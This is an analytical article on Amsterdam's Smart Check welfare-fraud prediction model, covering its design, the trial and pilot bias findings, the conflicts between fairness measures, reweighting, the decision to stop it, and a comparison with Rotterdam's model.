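Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, which adds up a separate, visible contribution from each input. Its 15 inputs included data on earlier benefits, income, assets, housing and the number of addresses on file. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them, such as postcodes. The model labelled any application scoring above 0.56 as worth investigating. One employee then checked that label, another investigated if necessary and a third made the decision.

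The developers trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports, which later analysed the model, describes two weaknesses in this data. The city admitted that its staff had applied the label "investigation worthy" subjectively, so the model could learn their prejudices. Also, more than half of the training cases had that label, while caseworkers in practice flagged only about 7% of people.

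The second weakness probably made the scores too high. Suppose that half of the training cases and 7% of real applications were worth investigating, and that the two sets differed in no other way. The true odds for an application scoring 0.56 would then be

$$\frac{0.56}{0.44} \times \frac{0.07/0.93}{0.50/0.50} \approx 0.096$$

which is a probability of about 9%. For a flagged application to have at least a 56% chance of deserving an investigation, the city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94. This is only a rough guide, because the 7% measures what caseworkers flagged and not how many applications really had problems.

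The Participation Council, an advisory group of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and other representatives, opposed the project from the start. In March 2022 it advised the city to stop. It considered age a discriminatory risk factor and thought processing every applicant's data was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city removed age and some other inputs but continued the project. Making the model readable could not resolve the objection about proportionality, because the council understood what the city was doing and disagreed with it.

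### The trial without consequences

The city ran the first model on applications made between 26 April 2021 and 28 March 2022. Experts re-investigated the flagged applications, and their findings did not affect the applicants. Non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch ones. Applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women.

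The city also measured its caseworkers' mistakes, which governments rarely do before introducing a model. The caseworkers showed the opposite bias, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often. Amsterdam therefore had a baseline for comparison and knew that leaving the work to people would also involve bias.

Lighthouse Reports compares four measures of whether the first model treats two groups equally. For each group, let $p$ be the base rate, the share of applications that really are worth investigating.

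| Measure | What it tells | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag rate, $s$ | Share of the group that the model flags | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| False positive share, $f$ | Share of the whole group that it flags wrongly | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| False discovery rate, $d = f/s$ | Share of its flags that are wrong | 33.33% | 39.60% |
| False positive rate, $r = f/(1-p)$ | Share of people with sound applications that it flags | 43.88% | 25.86% |

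The third row follows from the first two, since 17.68/53.04 is 33.33% and 13.70/34.58 is about 39.6%. The model looks biased against non-Dutch applicants on three measures and against Dutch applicants on one. A city official defending the model could truthfully have said that its flags were more reliable for non-Dutch applicants.

The last row makes it possible to recover the base rates, because $1-p = f/r$:

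$$p_{\text{non-Dutch}} = 1 - \frac{17.68}{43.88} \approx 59.7\% \qquad p_{\text{Dutch}} = 1 - \frac{13.70}{25.86} \approx 47.0\%$$

These rates are close to those in the training data and far above the 7% that caseworkers flagged, so they probably don't describe ordinary applicants. Biased labels could also explain part of the gap between the rates. If staff were quicker to call a non-Dutch person's application suspicious, the non-Dutch base rate would look higher than it was.

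### Which measures can be equal together

The definitions in the table give a single equation for each group:

$$f = s\,d = r\,(1-p)$$

Suppose that the base rates differ and that the model wrongly flags at least some people in each group. It follows that

- the false positive share and the false positive rate cannot both be equal across the groups
- the flag rate, the false discovery rate and the false positive rate cannot all be equal, though any two of them can be
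- the flag rate, the false discovery rate and the false positive share can all be equal, and if two of them are, so is the third.

If the groups have the same base rate, all four measures can be equal across them. A model that never flags anyone wrongly also avoids the conflict, because three of the measures are then zero for everyone and only the flag rates can differ.

Amsterdam chose to equalise the false positive share so that each group would carry the same burden of pointless investigations. It rejected the false discovery rate as too focused on efficiency. The choice is defensible, but the false positive share divides wrong flags by everyone in the group, including people whose applications did contain mistakes. If the city had cut the non-Dutch share from 17.68% to the Dutch 13.70% while the base rates stayed the same, the false positive rate, which counts only people whose applications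 were correct, would have been 34.0% (13.70/40.3) for non-Dutch applicants and 25.86% for Dutch applicants. A non-Dutch applicant who had filled in the form correctly would therefore still have been almost a third more likely to be flagged than a Dutch applicant who had done the same.

The correction could also have widened the gap in false discovery rates, the share of flags that are wrong. If the model had still flagged 53.04% of non-Dutch applicants, only 25.8% of those flags would have been wrong, and the gap would have grown from about 6 points to 14. Lighthouse Reports found that this gap did grow substantially when the city corrected its model.

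Lighthouse Reports goes too far in concluding that reducing bias on one measure will always increase it on another, because the equation only rules out full equality. If a better model halved the wrong flags in both groups and found just as many faulty applications, all four gaps would shrink. An agency facing this conflict can therefore look for better data before deciding which group should bear more of the errors.

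### Reweighting the training data

The city corrected the model by making some past cases count for more than others. Suppose the training data had 1,000 applicants with a Western nationality and 1,000 with a non-Western nationality, and 400 of the first group and 600 of the second were worth investigating. If the developers counted each of the 400 as 1.25 cases and each of the 600 as about 0.83, both groups would appear to have 500 applicants worth investigating. They would adjust the remaining applicants the opposite way. The model would then be less likely to treat inputs associated with a non-Western nationality as warning signs.

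The correction worked by the city's chosen measure. The model became equally likely to wrongly flag Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, and the difference between Western and non-Western nationalities almost disappeared. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers at identifying applications worth investigating.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that balancing one characteristic would not guarantee fairness for combinations of characteristics. For example, a model could wrongly flag 5 of 100 migrant men and 25 of 100 migrant women, and the 15% average for migrants could still match the rate for everyone else. Lighthouse Reports found a related problem with full-time parents, whom the first model wrongly flagged more often than other people. Reweighting widened the difference. The city had not checked whether applicants had children.

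Reweighting produces a new model, so the safest next step would have been another silent run on recent applications, but the city went on to a live pilot.

### The live pilot

Accounts of the pilot's dates differ. Lighthouse Reports dates it from June to August 2023, while Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, dates it from April to August. The *Researchworthiness* entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register gives April to July but lists an end date of September. The city had planned to begin in March. All three accounts place the model in live use in June and July. It scored nearly 1,600 applications in total.

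The bias came back in the opposite direction. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were more likely than non-Dutch applicants. The model also sent more people to investigators than before, although the city had built it to send fewer, and the investigations were barely more likely to find a problem. Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold was too low, which the city could easily have fixed. It finds the reversed bias harder to explain.

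The city's evaluation was more favourable. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, it found that the model seemed to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The finding on false positives is hard to reconcile with the journalists' findings, because a model that flags more people and is right about the same share of them must also wrongly flag more people.

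The pilot's size may explain why the city could not settle the question of bias. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 72 of the 800 men and 88 of the 800 women. The number for women is 22% higher, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large nearly one time in five. If the model had wrongly flagged 216 men and 264 women, the difference would also be 22%, but chance would produce a gap that large less than one time in a hundred, so the percentage alone is weak evidence about the model.

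The city could also no longer compare the model's selections with those of caseworkers. Lighthouse Reports wrote that the model fully replaced the old screening during the pilot, so nobody could see which of the same applications caseworkers would have flagged. According to the Pulitzer Center, a person reviewed each application alongside the model. Both accounts could be partly right, since the register describes an employee checking the applications that the model flagged. But that check was not an independent comparison, because the employee started from the model's selection.

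This mattered because caseworkers had also wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often in the earlier tests. The model might have been either less or more biased against them than caseworkers would have been that summer. The applicants might also have changed since the trial. The city could have found out by sending a random half of the applications to caseworkers for the first check and comparing the results.

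### The decision to stop

In early November 2023, de Zwart recommended ending the project. He argued that the algorithm carried an unavoidable risk of automating unequal treatment and that the city had not shown enough need for it to justify that risk. Later that month, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the project because the city could not be certain of preventing unintended discrimination. On 17 April 2024, council members agreed with his decision. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* instead dates the end of the project to the fall of 2024.

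No pilot could have met a standard of certainty, and the city's caseworkers would have failed it too. A fairer test would have been a limit set in advance, such as a maximum gap in wrong flags between women and men, relative to the gap in the caseworkers' own decisions. The city could also have used that limit to calculate how many applications the pilot needed.

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, accepted that the city could not "definitely" rule out discrimination but wanted about 12 more months to test and improve the model. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that stopping meant returning to a process with its own biases. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council agreed that the existing process discriminated and said the council had always argued this. She and other advocates wanted the city to deal with rising living costs and the distrust that welfare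 recipients face.

The executive still saw a role for algorithms only weeks before Groot Wassink stopped the project. On 10 October, after the pilot's live run had ended, the mayor and aldermen wrote to the regional audit office that a ban was unnecessary and that a well-designed algorithm could be more objective than caseworkers (Gemeente Amsterdam, *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen*, 2023). They also agreed that high-risk algorithms should in future need their own approval.

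Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the city council, objected that councillors had heard about Smart Check only in March 2023, after years of work on it. She thought elected politicians should first have discussed whether the city should profile applicants at all. Smart Check cost roughly €535,000, including €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. IJmker recalled a colleague's suggestion that the money could have paid for staff to contact people in need.

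The register marks Smart Check as out of use. However, the entry, last changed in September 2025, still states that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process and judges applications better than staff. It does not explain why the city stopped using the model.

### Rotterdam's model and the journalists' access

Rotterdam had used a more complex model and adopted it with fewer checks. From 2017 to 2021, the city ranked its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients using a gradient boosting machine with 500 decision trees and 315 inputs. The inputs included age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. The city investigated about 1,000 of the highest-ranked people each year on average.

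According to Lighthouse Reports, internal documents showed that the model was only 50% more accurate than random selection. About 21% of randomly selected recipients had broken a rule, so perhaps 32% of those the model selected had. The city's code included a test for whether some groups were over-represented among recipients with high scores, but nobody had run it.

Rotterdam's audit office, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, criticised that city's model in 2021. Its report, *gekleurde technologie*, states that nobody could trace the ethical choices behind the model, and that people invited for a re-examination could not see what part it had played. Rotterdam suspended the model that year because internal assessments had found bias that the city could not remove. The city had already changed the inputs four times.

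It took journalists nearly two years to get the code, the model and the training data. Rotterdam handed over the model after long negotiations but refused to release the data, then accidentally disclosed it inside a file of charts. According to Feathers in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms*, the public first got a full picture of the model six years after Rotterdam began using it.

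Amsterdam released its code and documents at once. Privacy law prevented it from sharing individual records, so the journalists sent their tests to city officials, who ran them and returned totals for each group. This is a promising way to audit a model, but the journalists had to trust the city's figures. The city also could not reproduce its original split between training and test data, and its new figures for the reweighted model differed from those in its bias report by more than rounding could explain. Lighthouse Reports saw no sign of manipulation. The totals covered one characteristic at a time, so the journalists could not see how the model treated migrant women, for example.

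### What readability added and what the trials found

Smart Check was easier to discuss because its 15 inputs fit on one page. The Participation Council objected to the use of age before the model affected anyone. Few people could have reviewed Rotterdam's 315 inputs in the same way. But the council needed only a list of the inputs, which an agency can publish for any model. Staff could also see which data had led to a flag, though the pilot's results don't show whether this helped them reject wrong flags.

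Journalists learned a lot about Rotterdam's model, without being able to read it, by running it on copies of the same records with only the language entries changed. People with poor Dutch were about 2.2 times as likely to get a high-risk score as people with good Dutch. But the journalists did not know which welfare recipients in Rotterdam had broken the rules, so they could not calculate any of the error rates they later obtained for Amsterdam.

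Reading Smart Check would not have revealed those rates either. None of its 15 inputs was nationality or gender, so a reader could not have found a line that penalised migrants or women. The city found the first bias because the trial compared flags with investigators' findings for each group. The live pilot then showed that the correction had not held and that the model was sending too many people to investigators. This testing put some applicants through pointless investigations, but far fewer than if the city had first used the model on everyone for four years, as Rotterdam did.

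The city could not tell from the pilot why the bias had reversed, and the model's readability would have been most useful for finding out. The developers could have looked up which inputs raised the scores of wrongly flagged women, then checked whether those inputs had become more common among women or less reliable as warning signs. The city could have done this on stored applications, without investigating anyone, during the extra year de Koning wanted.
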